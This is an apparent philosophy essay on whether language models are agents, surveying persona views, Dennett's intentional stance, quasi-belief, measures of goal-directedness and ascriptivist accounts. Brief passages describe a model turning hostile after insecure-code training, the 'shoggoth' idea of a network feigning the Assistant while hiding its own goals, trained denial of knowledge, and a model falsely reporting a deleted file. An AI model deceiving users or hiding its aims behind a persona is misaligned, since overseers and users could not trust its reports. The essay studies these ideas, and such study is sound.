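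Their model case is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Its metabolism continually builds its own parts and the membrane around them, which gives it individuality. It will fall apart if this stops, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad, whatever anyone else thinks. They call this normativity. The bacterium also changes its own movement to reach the sugar, so it is the source of the interaction, whereas a bacterium carried by a current would not be. They hold that agency requires all three.

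Language models seem to fail the individuality condition, since people build them and keep them running, and answering questions does nothing to maintain the model. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard to say what the individual would be, because the hardware works the same way whatever it is processing.

One reply is that acting has little to do with keeping oneself in existence. A patient on a ventilator does not keep herself breathing, yet she can decide to write a letter. Barandiaran and Almendros can answer that she sustains herself at another level, because they think a person's habits also form a network that maintains itself. For example, someone remains a philosopher partly by doing philosophy. But this answer makes it less obvious that a chatbot fails to sustain itself. Its replies become part of its input, so answering in one character can make it more likely to continue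 in that character. This pattern is self-sustaining in a sense, though it is very short-lived and the user can end it by closing the window.

On normativity, they object that a model's goals come from outside, through the training objective, and that nothing is at stake for it. As evidence, they say that models never "realize" a mistake unless someone prompts them to. This no longer holds. Coding agents test their own work and fix what fails, and Marks and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5 denying that 3 + 5 = 8 and then correcting itself within the same reply. The argument about outside goals is also weak by itself, since many of our own goals came from evolution and our parents.

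Barandiaran and Almendros are right about the difference in stakes. A bacterium that fails to find sugar dies, while a chatbot that gives a wrong answer carries on as before. This would show that models are not agents if goals had to grow out of a need to survive. But people often pursue goals that do nothing for their survival and sometimes endanger it. Barandiaran and Almendros would trace those goals to preserving an identity, which is a much looser idea than staying alive.

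They regard the third condition as partly met. A model does nothing until a prompt arrives, and they compare its operation to something rolling downhill. But the model's output changes the landscape it rolls through, especially when it writes plans and uses tools. List, answering a similar objection from Sven Nyholm, compares a system waiting for a prompt to a hibernating animal, whose agency is temporarily dormant. He also imagines a drone that guards a coastline for long periods and responds flexibly to threats nobody has defined in advance. In any case, needing an outside trigger cannot disqualify a system, because the bacterium also responds to one, sugar.

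If Barandiaran and Almendros are right, we should call a language model an "interlocutor automaton" rather than an agent. They describe its behaviour as structured by purposes it absorbed from human writing. But an internal state could encode such a purpose and help select the model's words even if nothing was at stake for the model. Their conditions for agency better support the view that chatbots are very unlike animals than the view that no goal-like state causes what chatbots say.

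### The network or the Assistant

If some such state does cause a reply, it is still unclear whose state it is. List says that free will would belong to the whole system that makes the choices, not to the computer it runs on. This rules out the processor, but the state could still belong to either the network or the Assistant.

According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, a network learns during pre-training to simulate many characters, because it cannot predict text about people without modelling what they want and believe. In one of their examples, a base model continues a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. The base model has David write a lukewarm reference. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

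After researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple requests, it also expressed desires to harm people or take over the world. When the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, nearly the same training did not have this broad effect. Both results make sense if training teaches the network what sort of character the Assistant is, because somebody who slips flaws into code unasked is probably malicious, while somebody who does it on request is probably just being helpful.

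Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains. They describe a range of views that differ on what, if anything, has goals besides the Assistant.

| View | What has goals | Would understanding the Assistant be enough to predict the replies? |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth (named after an alien monster) | The network itself, which plays the Assistant for its own reasons | No, since the network could drop the act |
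| Router | The characters, plus a simple mechanism that picks which one speaks | Not always |
| Actor | A second human-like character, who plays the Assistant | Only if the actor stays faithful to the part |
| Narrative | The characters, and in a loose sense the story they are in | No, since the plot may turn |
| Operating system | Only the simulated characters | Yes, apart from faults in the simulation |

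On the router view, a chatbot can mislead a user without any character in it lying. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might normally simulate Alice but switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the denial comes from Bob, who really doesn't know what happened.

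There is some evidence against the more extreme views. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and wrote more of the file. A network with strong goals of its own would presumably show them outside the chat format too, and Marks and colleagues mostly do not see this. But they report a coin-flip experiment in which the Assistant's preferences seemed to affect text in the user's turn, which would be unexpected if the network only predicted text. They also note that networks trained from scratch on games such as chess have learned to pursue goals without human characters to copy. More post-training might therefore add goals that belong to no character, although post-training grew a great deal during 2025 and they did not find that the Assistant became a worse guide to behaviour.

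If the operating system view is roughly right, the network has no desires of its own, only representations of what the Assistant desires. Novelists have similar representations of their characters' desires. In the story, David's ambition causes the lukewarm reference, but the novelist's idea of David's ambition causes the sentence about the reference. David himself causes nothing, and by the same reasoning neither would the Assistant.

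The comparison breaks down because a novelist has her own wishes for the book and could decide to make David generous, whereas on this view there are no further wishes behind the Assistant's. The Assistant's lines can also have effects outside the story, as when a coding assistant writes a command that runs on a real computer. The representation of what the Assistant wants then makes the wanted outcome more likely, which is most of what Stalnaker requires of a desire. The Assistant's desires would then be states of the network and derived causes of its replies. On the shoggoth view, the same representations would serve some further goal, and they would explain the replies only while playing the Assistant served that goal.

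## Agency as a pattern found by interpretation

If beliefs and desires are internal states that cause an agent's behaviour, we need some way to tell which states they are. Daniel Dennett thought we could attribute beliefs and desires without identifying such states. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having them, however it works inside. This is a form of interpretivism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be well interpreted as having them. Dennett applied it to people as much as to machines.

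### Three stances

Dennett described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we work from the thing's physical state and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we ignore most of the physics and assume that the thing will do what its makers built it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring. In the intentional stance, we ask what the thing would believe in its situation and what it wants, and predict that it will do whatever makes sense given both.

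All three stances apply to the chatbot that apologised for not knowing Michael Batkin's sport. From the physical stance, we would have to track the electrical state of the chips, which nobody could do by hand in a lifetime. An engineer who knew how the developers had trained the model might predict an apology from the design stance. A user could predict it just as well by assuming that the chatbot doesn't know who Batkin is and doesn't want to mislead anyone. The user could also predict other behaviour from this assumption, for instance that the chatbot would answer if someone pasted Batkin's biography into the chat.

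Such predictions are rough. Dennett (1991) notes in *Real Patterns* that someone using the intentional stance in chess can usually eliminate only ninety percent of the legal moves, which would leave three out of thirty. Rough predictions suit language models because sampling makes their exact wording hard to predict. The user can correctly expect an apology without knowing how it will begin.

### When a pattern is real

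A description can be convenient for predicting something without being true of it. Dennett answers that beliefs are abstract objects, rather like centres of gravity. A ring's centre of gravity lies in the empty space inside it, but engineers do not usually worry about whether it exists. Dennett also defines his own "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It exists in the same sense as a centre of gravity, but it is no use to anybody. He thinks we should take centres of gravity seriously because they help us represent real forces, and beliefs because they help us pick out real patterns in what people do.

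To explain what makes a pattern real, Dennett uses six printed rectangles of 900 dots each. One program printed them all as a row of black bars, with more random noise in some than in others. Anyone can transmit a rectangle by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits and which Dennett calls the bit map. Describing the bars and then listing the dots that break the pattern may be shorter. By his criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

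How much shorter the description is depends on the noise. If each dot has a probability e of being wrong, then the best possible code for the exceptions needs on average about

900 × [−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)] bits

Specifying which dots are wrong takes about 73 bits if 1% of them are wrong and 730 bits if 25% are, plus a few more to describe the bars. If half the dots are wrong, it takes 900 bits, and describing the bars saves nothing. The bars have then disappeared, although the same program printed them. With 25% noise the bars are still real, even though a description that mentions only the bars gets a quarter of the dots wrong.

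A belief can be a real pattern in someone's behaviour even if predictions based on it often fail. Unlike Jerry Fodor, Dennett did not expect the brain to contain a separate formula for each belief. He once called his view instrumentalism, which suggests that beliefs are only useful fictions. Stich reports in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that Dennett came to see the label as "a tactical error" and regarded himself as a sort of realist.

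Dennett's patterns do not depend on who is looking. Creatures with different senses or interests might miss patterns that are obvious to us and notice others that we cannot see, but he says the patterns would have been there all along. In this respect a belief is more like a traffic jam than like the Plough. (Whether a pattern of this kind can also cause anything is a separate question.)

*How Beliefs are like Colors* (Curry 2021) defends interpretivism about the beliefs people ascribe to each other in everyday life. Curry writes elsewhere that to believe something is "to be aptly interpretable as believing" it. Curry separates these beliefs from the internal states that cognitive scientists posit as working parts of a mind, and argues that each can occur without the other. If so, probing for an internal state corresponding to "I don't know who Batkin is" would not show whether the chatbot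 had this belief.

Dennett's criterion is too easy to meet. For example, "Replies about obscure people usually begin with an apology" meets it by describing a chatbot's replies more briefly than a full transcript would, but it doesn't mention beliefs. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to realism and proposes a stricter criterion, on which a physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short program could interpret the system as having it. Another stricter approach is to ask whether a description in terms of beliefs and goals does better than one without them.

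### Quasi-beliefs

Many philosophers reject interpretivism because they think having a belief takes more than behaving in the right way. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers avoids this dispute by defining a new term, "quasi-belief", in a view he calls quasi-interpretivism. To have a quasi-belief that p is to be "behaviorally interpretable as believing that p" under some suitable method of interpretation (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). He defines quasi-desire in the same way. An interpretivist would offer the condition for quasi-belief as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define his term and leaves open whether language models have beliefs in the ordinary sense.

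On this definition, the chatbot quasi-believes that it has no reliable information about Batkin and quasi-desires not to mislead the user. It could instead quasi-desire to seem modest. Davidson would ask which desire caused the apology, but an interpretivist would compare the two interpretations' predictions in other situations, such as when the user says that modesty is annoying and asks for a frank opinion. If the interpretations agreed about everything the chatbot would do in any situation, an interpretivist would probably say that neither was more correct than the other.

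Chalmers admits that very simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A Roomba robot vacuum cleaner has them if it uses a map, because we can interpret it as believing that the flat has a certain layout and wanting to cover the floor. Congdon objects that ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, would also have them, since it seems to want to know more about the person typing. These examples are a good reason not to be impressed that a language model has some quasi-beliefs. But a Roomba has only a handful, while a modern chatbot has many, on almost any subject, and they are coherent enough to help us predict how it will answer new questions.

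Congdon also points out that a single prompt can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, for instance by telling it to act as a villain. One answer is that the model still quasi-desires to do what the user asks, and playing a villain is a way of doing it. Another is that the prompt produces a different quasi-agent. If the model drops the act when the user asks for real help with a crime, the first answer is more accurate, and if it helps with the crime, the second may be.

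### What has the quasi-beliefs

Chalmers thinks the quasi-agent is neither the model nor the hardware. As Congdon summarises the argument, the model is a set of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. One machine handles many chats at once, and one chat can move between machines. Chalmers also considers a virtual instance, meaning one model that several machines run in turn, but a company can switch models mid-conversation without seeming to destroy whoever the user was talking to.

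He settles on what he calls a thread. One running instance of a model is the successor of another if it receives the other's conversation history as its context. A thread is a series of instances in which each is the successor of the one before, and each counts as part of the thread only while it processes its own step of the conversation. If a machine in Virginia writes the apology about Batkin, and a machine in Texas receives the transcript and answers the user's next question, the two instances belong to the same thread. Two people who ask the same machine the same question are talking to two threads, and so to two quasi-agents.

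*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this to a website's shopping cart, which customers can rely on even though no single piece of hardware has to contain it. Jonathan Birch argues that this is not enough to make a persisting companion. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) quote his argument that the lasting companion is an illusion because ten exchanges might involve ten data centres, connected only by the text.

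Keeling and Street reply that a model's character exists in the conversation and not inside any one machine. If an exact copy of the model takes over with the same text, it will continue in the same way, and any description that predicted the character's behaviour before will still do so. They think a similar model can also be enough, and compare the character to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, whose role passes from one man to another. This is a good reply if the question is whether the same interpretation still works. It is less persuasive if Birch is asking whether the same subject still exists, because each man who takes the role of Roberts is a different person.

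Congdon thinks even threads are too large a unit. Someone could alternate between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet at every token, and Congdon, who hasn't tried this, expects the text would still be coherent. On a behavioural view, there would still be one quasi-agent if one set of quasi-beliefs predicted the alternating text. But the example counts against relying on threads alone, since the continuity would come from both the text and how similarly the two models treat it.

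### Characters, players and a volleyball

Keeling and Street go further than Chalmers, arguing that if interpretivism is true, many of these characters plausibly have beliefs and desires. They leave open whether any character is conscious.

They do not think interpretability alone is enough for having a mind. They imagine Roberta and Callum playing Dungeons and Dragons, with Roberta as a ruthless queen. Callum can predict what the queen will do from her desire for order at court, or equally well from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her ideas about the queen. They conclude that the queen has no mind of her own, because the explanation in terms of Roberta needs fewer minds and still works when Roberta stops playing to argue about the rules.

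A chatbot's character would be like the queen if the network behind it were like Roberta. Keeling and Street think the network is not like Roberta, partly because networks outside the chat format show little sign of having aims of their own. They also consider the possibility that the character's mind is entirely the user's invention, as when the castaway Chuck befriends a volleyball named Wilson in the film *Cast Away*. If a second castaway separately guessed what Wilson was thinking, the two men would have no reason to agree, and they could not check their guesses against the ball's behavior. But two people who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can find out by making the request.

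This distinguishes a chatbot from a volleyball, but we can also test our guesses about a vending machine. The argument also depends on the claim that psychological descriptions predict a chatbot's behavior better than simpler ones do. Keeling and Street support this claim mainly by observing that users readily turn to such descriptions. They concede that it can fail when a user types "You are a pirate" and the model produces the usual pirate phrases, because the prompt and the model's training to predict text may be enough to explain the result.

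### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the comparison into a calculation, starting with three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the device description, "if it is too cold, start heating", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the room near this temperature". Describing the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves as a device takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but saying that it wants to win takes very few words.

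In their terms, a device description specifies directly how a system responds to what it observes. An agent description specifies a goal, and we derive the responses by working out what would achieve it, allowing for some mistakes. Let M_d be the average probability that the device descriptions give to the observed behaviour, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, and let M_g be the same for the agent descriptions. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

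P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

They tested this with a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions were rules that used only the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. In the agent descriptions, the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g, so a lower score means a better prediction.

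| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, by a little |

For the direct route, the gap of 6.85 means the path is about 940 (e^6.85) times more probable under the agent descriptions. The inefficient route still counts as an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

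In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device scored 64.5, an agent with a fixed goal scored 92.1, and an agent that could occasionally change its goal scored 30.3. Whether the path looks like the work of a device or an agent therefore depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. This matters for chatbots because they have to change what they are doing whenever the user changes the subject.

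The observer's computing power matters too. If we judge descriptions only by their length and ignore how long they take to compute, a device description can include a general program for pursuing goals, so it never has to be longer than the agent description by more than the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute. This supports Dennett's point that we need the intentional stance because we cannot do all the physics, but it also means that the stance's advantage depends partly on our limits.

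To apply the method to a chatbot, we would need strong rival descriptions that do not mention goals. A second neural network trained to copy the chatbot might well predict its replies better than any list of beliefs and desires. But it would be a far longer description, so the result would depend on how heavily we penalised length.

### Agents against chance

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure that needs no list of devices. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the amount by which the assumption that a system pursues a goal predicts its choices better than chance does. For a policy π, the rule by which the system chooses, and a utility function U, which scores outcomes by how well they meet the goal, the formula is

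MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π*(D | Pa_D) − ln(1/|D|) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions D. Pa_D is the information on which a decision depends, |D| is the number of options, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does. Each π* models a goal-seeker with a particular level of competence, and is as random as possible while achieving a given average utility. We use whichever π* predicts best. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats.

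Suppose that a mouse can see whether some cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 90% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The goal-seeking model says that the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

This is the softmax formula again, with β expressing how reliably the mouse does what is best for it. The most accurate model sets this probability to 0.9, which makes β equal to ln 3, or about 1.10. The measure is then

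0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37 nats

If the mouse went towards the cheese half the time, the two terms would cancel and the result would be 0. MacDermott and colleagues calculate a score of 0.19 for a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69, the maximum for two options, for one that always does. A mouse that went the wrong way 90% of the time would score 0.37, because avoiding the cheese that reliably is just as unlikely to be an accident as approaching it that reliably. We could instead have the formula give such a mouse a negative score.

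MEG measures whether a goal predicts better than chance, but Dennett asked whether it predicts better than the other stances. A thermostat that always switches the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm can get the maximum score, even though a simple rule describes it just as well. The triangle that ran in circles might also score highly if we chose running in circles as its goal.

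Choosing which goal to measure is a serious problem for language models. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if we allow any utility function over a system's own actions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed, because its goal can be to do exactly what it does. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative. For the Batkin reply, it would be better to measure an effect of the text, such as whether the user ends up with a false belief about Batkin. We would also have to include the user's instructions in the definition of the goal, since a chatbot that is brief or thorough on request may not seem to be aiming at any particular length.

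### Block's lookup table

All these methods rely only on what a system does, so they cannot distinguish two systems that would always do the same thing. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block used an imaginary machine to argue that judging a system by its behavior alone is a mistake.

Block supposes that programmers have written down every sensible typed conversation that could take place within a certain time, say an hour, and stored them all in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. At each later turn, it finds one that begins with everything said so far. It could discuss Batkin, chess or the user's divorce as well as a person could. But Block holds that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in the conversation belongs to the programmers.

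The machine seems to meet Dennett's criterion. Its table works like a bit map of possible conversations, and a description in terms of beliefs and desires would be vastly shorter than the table. The machine would also get the same score as a person who gave the same replies.

Nobody could build the machine Block imagined. If there were only ten sensible ways to continue at each token, there would be 10^100 conversations of 100 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Block anticipated this objection and answered that an imaginary case is enough, because his point is about what intelligence is. But the numbers do affect what real conversations are evidence for. A language model with a trillion weights cannot contain a separate entry for each conversation, so it must use the same internal resources in a great many of them. Block can accept that good conversation is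 therefore evidence of the right internal organisation, because this does not make conversation all there is to having a mind.

An interpretivist could also add a requirement about that organisation. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish pure interpretationism, on which a system has certain beliefs if it can be interpreted as having them, from supplemented interpretationism, which also requires some background conditions. They note that the pure view might imply that thermometers have beliefs. A suitable condition for Block's case would be that the same states help to produce behaviour in many different situations. The "can't answer" features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku seem to meet this condition, whereas deleting an entry from Block's table would affect only conversations that reach that entry. The condition is sensible, but adopting it means accepting that a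 system's internal organisation matters.

Keeling and Street's treatment of the queen suggests a way to save the pure view. Callum can predict the queen by thinking about Roberta, and we could predict Block's machine by thinking about its programmers, who guessed all our questions and chose every answer. We would then find real beliefs and desires, but they would belong to the programmers. This doesn't help with a table filled by pure chance, although nobody would have reason to expect such a table's next line to make sense without having inspected it.

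For Chalmers the machine is no problem at all. It has quasi-beliefs, and he never said that these were beliefs.

### Missing cheese, stones and brands of cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections target MEG.

In one example, the mouse is in a grid that contains no cheese. No route is better than any other, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from the best possible way to get cheese. In another, a stone replaces the mouse. It cannot move, so its behaviour is also as good as it could be. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard recognise that this may answer the examples, but reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in such a case, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal.

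That is true, but MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as evidence, and say that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. The missing cheese does reveal a limitation. A person who searches the house for keys she left at work is pursuing a goal, and we can tell because we consider what she believes as well as what is there. We could test whether the mouse wants cheese by putting some back. Doing the same for the stone would not change its behavior, so we should not attribute a desire for cheese to it.

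Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think MEG's result here depends on how we formalise the case. But if both directions have the same utility, the goal-seeking model is completely random, and every policy scores 0. The score can change only if we decide the mouse cares about something else, such as the route, which would be a different goal.

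Their objection about the granularity of goals is much harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Experiments can separate some of these goals, for instance by offering a different cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand, but we can always describe the goal more finely. These differences can be important for chatbots. A model that wants users to have true beliefs and a model that wants users to think it honest would both apologise about Batkin, but they might behave differently when the user can't check the answer.

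There is probably no fact about which of the most specific descriptions of a goal is right. If someone reaches for a biscuit, it may be indeterminate whether she wants a biscuit or that particular biscuit, but this is no reason to doubt that she wants something to eat. The indeterminacy limits how precisely we can state a goal. Dennett did not claim that every goal has a single correct description, which is the claim this indeterminacy would refute.

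Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that goals have no unique internal signature, because many different settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. This result is weak evidence about language models because sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal in the relevant sense, and because researchers usually look for goals in activations rather than raw weights.

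MEG is also hard to apply to interacting systems, because it treats one system as making decisions in an environment that follows fixed probabilities. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to anticipate the other, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. A conversation also has two parties who adjust to each other, so measuring a chatbot's goals realistically would run into the same difficulty.

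### Relative or unreal

The results of these methods depend on choices: which agents to consider, which variables to include, how finely to describe a goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency in general. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and say that we can measure it only relative to a reference frame, which consists of four commitments:

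- where the boundary between the system and its surroundings lies
- which causal variables we use to decide whether the system is the source of its actions
- what counts as pursuing a goal in a meaningful way
- which changes in behaviour count as adapting

The third is necessary because any system's outputs are consistent with some goal. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees might have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock might have the goal of appearing to be a rock.

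Each commitment matters for a chatbot. If the boundary includes the random number generator, the system itself picks "I" over "Tennis"; otherwise, it only sets their probabilities. Whether a chatbot with frozen weights adapts depends on what we count as a change, as it does under Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent.

Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, but their argument shows only that several choices are possible. A frame in which rocks try to convince people of things predicts nothing we did not already know. They suggest that predictive or explanatory power could guide the selection of frames, but leave this to further research.

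Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from similar considerations that a measurement reveals only a relation between a system and the framework we use to study it. But such relations can be objective, as velocity is. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both descriptions are true, and it would be false to say that she is moving at 50 relative to the track. Similarly, once we have fixed the mouse's options, its possible outcomes and the goal, a mouse that heads for the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.37 whoever does the calculation. Measuring the mouse's agency within a framework does not create that agency.

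The comparison with velocity is imperfect. Physicists have exact rules for converting a velocity from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues have not yet given even a mathematical definition of a frame for agency. But the seat and the track are equally good frames for describing the passenger, whereas some frames for agency predict much better than others, which gives us a reason to prefer them.

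Curry's comparison with colour gives the perceiver a role that the comparison with velocity does not. On the relationalist theories Curry draws on, a thing's colour depends partly on its relation to those who perceive it. Which patterns are worth calling beliefs may likewise depend on our limited memory and computing power, as the calculations of Orseau and colleagues suggest. A Martian who could easily compute every activation might have no use for the claim that the chatbot didn't want to mislead anyone. But it could still check whether people who relied on that claim predicted the chatbot's replies better than people who did not.

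## Agency as a status people confer or a fiction they join in

Dennett thought beliefs and desires are patterns that would exist even if nobody noticed them. On other views, agency would disappear if people stopped treating anything as an agent. Some defenders of these views compare agency to a legal status, which people can grant and take away, and others compare it to a part in a game of make-believe.

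### "He did it"

In 1949, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that sentences like "he did it" mainly ascribe responsibility rather than describe what happened or what caused it. *Geach and Ascriptivism* (Duarte d'Almeida, 2016) sets out his argument. Suppose we see Smith hit a woman, and we say, "Smith hit her." Then we learn that she got in his way while he was hammering in a nail, or that she was about to attack him, or that a bully forced him to do it. Hart thought we would no longer say simply that Smith hit her, although nobody disputes that the blow landed. If the sentence had only described the blow, we would have no reason to take it back.

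Hart modelled this on the law of contract. An offer, an acceptance and something given in exchange normally make a valid contract, but not if, for example, one party deceived the other. He called such concepts "defeasible" and thought nobody could define them by listing necessary and sufficient conditions. He believed the concept of a human action was defeasible too.

In the 1960s, Peter Geach objected that people can use these sentences without ascribing anything to anyone. Consider this argument:

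1. If Smith hit her, he owes her an apology.
2. Smith hit her.
3. So he owes her an apology.

Someone who asserts the first line does not accuse anyone. But the argument is valid only if "Smith hit her" means the same in both of the first two lines, so its meaning cannot be the act of accusing Smith. The same applies to "If the chatbot decided to refuse, rewording the question won't help". Geach and others also pointed out that Hart had chosen an unusual example, since most actions, such as watering a plant, do not call for a verdict on anyone.

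Hart accepted Geach's criticism and disowned the essay. Duarte d'Almeida thinks this was a mistake, because Hart's main argument was about defeasibility and did not depend on what people do by saying the sentence. This seems right, but the argument from defeasibility also has a weakness. Suppose a user says that a model refused her request, then learns that a safety filter blocked the request before the model could answer. She will take back what she said because she was wrong about the cause. Similarly, when we learn that Smith was hammering in a nail, we learn that no intention to hit the woman caused the blow.

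Hart rejected this kind of explanation because he thought the excuses had no single psychological element in common. For instance, if Smith was defending himself, he did intend the blow. But we would probably still say that he hit her, and add that he had a good reason.

### A licence to act

Agency could be a status that people confer, as marriage is. When a registrar pronounces a couple married, the words give them that status. From then on, "they are married" describes them, and it means the same inside an "if" clause as it does on its own. Geach's objection therefore does not work against every view on which agency depends on other people.

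Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024), in *The Matrix of AI Agency*, call agency "a socially granted license to issue actions". People grant it in their dealings with one another and monitor how its holders use it. On this view, we would tell agents from non-agents by looking at which abilities people attribute to something and how much power it has relative to others in a social network.

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, put more weight on accountability. They follow the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman in dividing agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that other people can praise or blame the agent, recognise its rights and duties, and ask it for reasons. Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions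 of an agent from AI research in the mid-1990s. All six included control and design, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any kind of accountability. He thought that a system might owe a favour to another that had helped it.

Timaite and Castelle would judge whether users treat a chatbot as an agent in this full sense by asking whether the users would blame it for a mistake, consider it answerable for what it did, or give it a present and expect one in return. They cite an experiment in which ChatGPT seemed like an agent to some people who talked with it but not to others. On their view, the model can be an agent for one group and not for the other, whereas if agency were a property of the model, one group would be wrong.

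They say something similar about researchers who test whether models deceive people. Some of these researchers tell the model "You want to achieve X", which treats it as having goals before the experiment has started. This is a reasonable criticism of tests that supply the goal, but it does not show that the deception exists only for the researchers. If a model falsely tells a user that it has deleted a file, the file is still there whatever anyone thinks of the model.

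A licence to do something is also different from the ability to do it. Many people without a licence are able to drive, and a child too young to sign a contract can still decide to hide it. Timaite and Castelle could answer that agency also includes accountability, which depends on other people. But the other half of their definition is flexibility, which seems to be mostly about what a system can do. So they have not established their claim that it is incoherent to treat agency as at least partly a property of a model.

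They worry that companies benefit when the public regards models as agents, because people may then blame the model for harm instead of its developers. They warn that giving AI agents legal personhood could lead to "agency washing", in which corporations avoid liability for what their products do. They would prefer regulators to license AI agents explicitly, and point out that California has both granted and revoked such licences for self-driving cars.

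This worry is reasonable whether or not agency is a status. A company could exaggerate a model's independence to avoid paying damages even if the model had some goals of its own. But calling something an agent need not protect the people behind it from liability. Employers are often liable for what their employees do, even though employees are agents. Timaite and Castelle note that some legal scholars want to treat AI agents in a similar way.

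*Human–LLM Asymmetry*, a blog post from June 2026, applies attribution to both sides of a conversation. It says that agency is "not a causal primitive" in the person or in the model, but something people attribute, after the fact, to a stable pattern in the exchange. It also denies that agency is a dispensable illusion. The post moves too quickly from saying that agency is not a basic cause to saying that it produces nothing, since agency could be a derived cause.

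### Chatbots as make-believe

A status such as a licence is real once people grant it. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, however, Mallory (2023) thinks that we usually only pretend that today's chatbots are agents when we talk with them. On some theories, words mean something only if a speaker intends to communicate, and on others only if the speaker follows conventions and could have done otherwise. Chatbots seem to fail both tests, so what they write should be meaningless, yet people learn things from it. Mallory concludes that the text is literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful.

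He relies on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which something is fictional if the players of a game are supposed to imagine it. When children agree that the floor is lava, they are supposed to imagine that stepping on it would burn them. Objects can also determine what players should imagine, and Walton calls these props. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience should imagine a dagger, regardless of what the banana's grower intended. Similarly, a line of text can make it fictional that someone has asked a question when nobody has.

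Mallory's main example is Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA playing a psychotherapist called DOCTOR. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He later wrote that even brief exposure to such a program could cause "powerful delusional thinking". Mallory doubts that she was deluded. If she had believed that DOCTOR was a person, she would presumably have believed that she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching it off at night. It seems more likely that she wanted privacy for an imagined conversation with a therapist, just as people cry when a character dies in a play without thinking that anyone has died.

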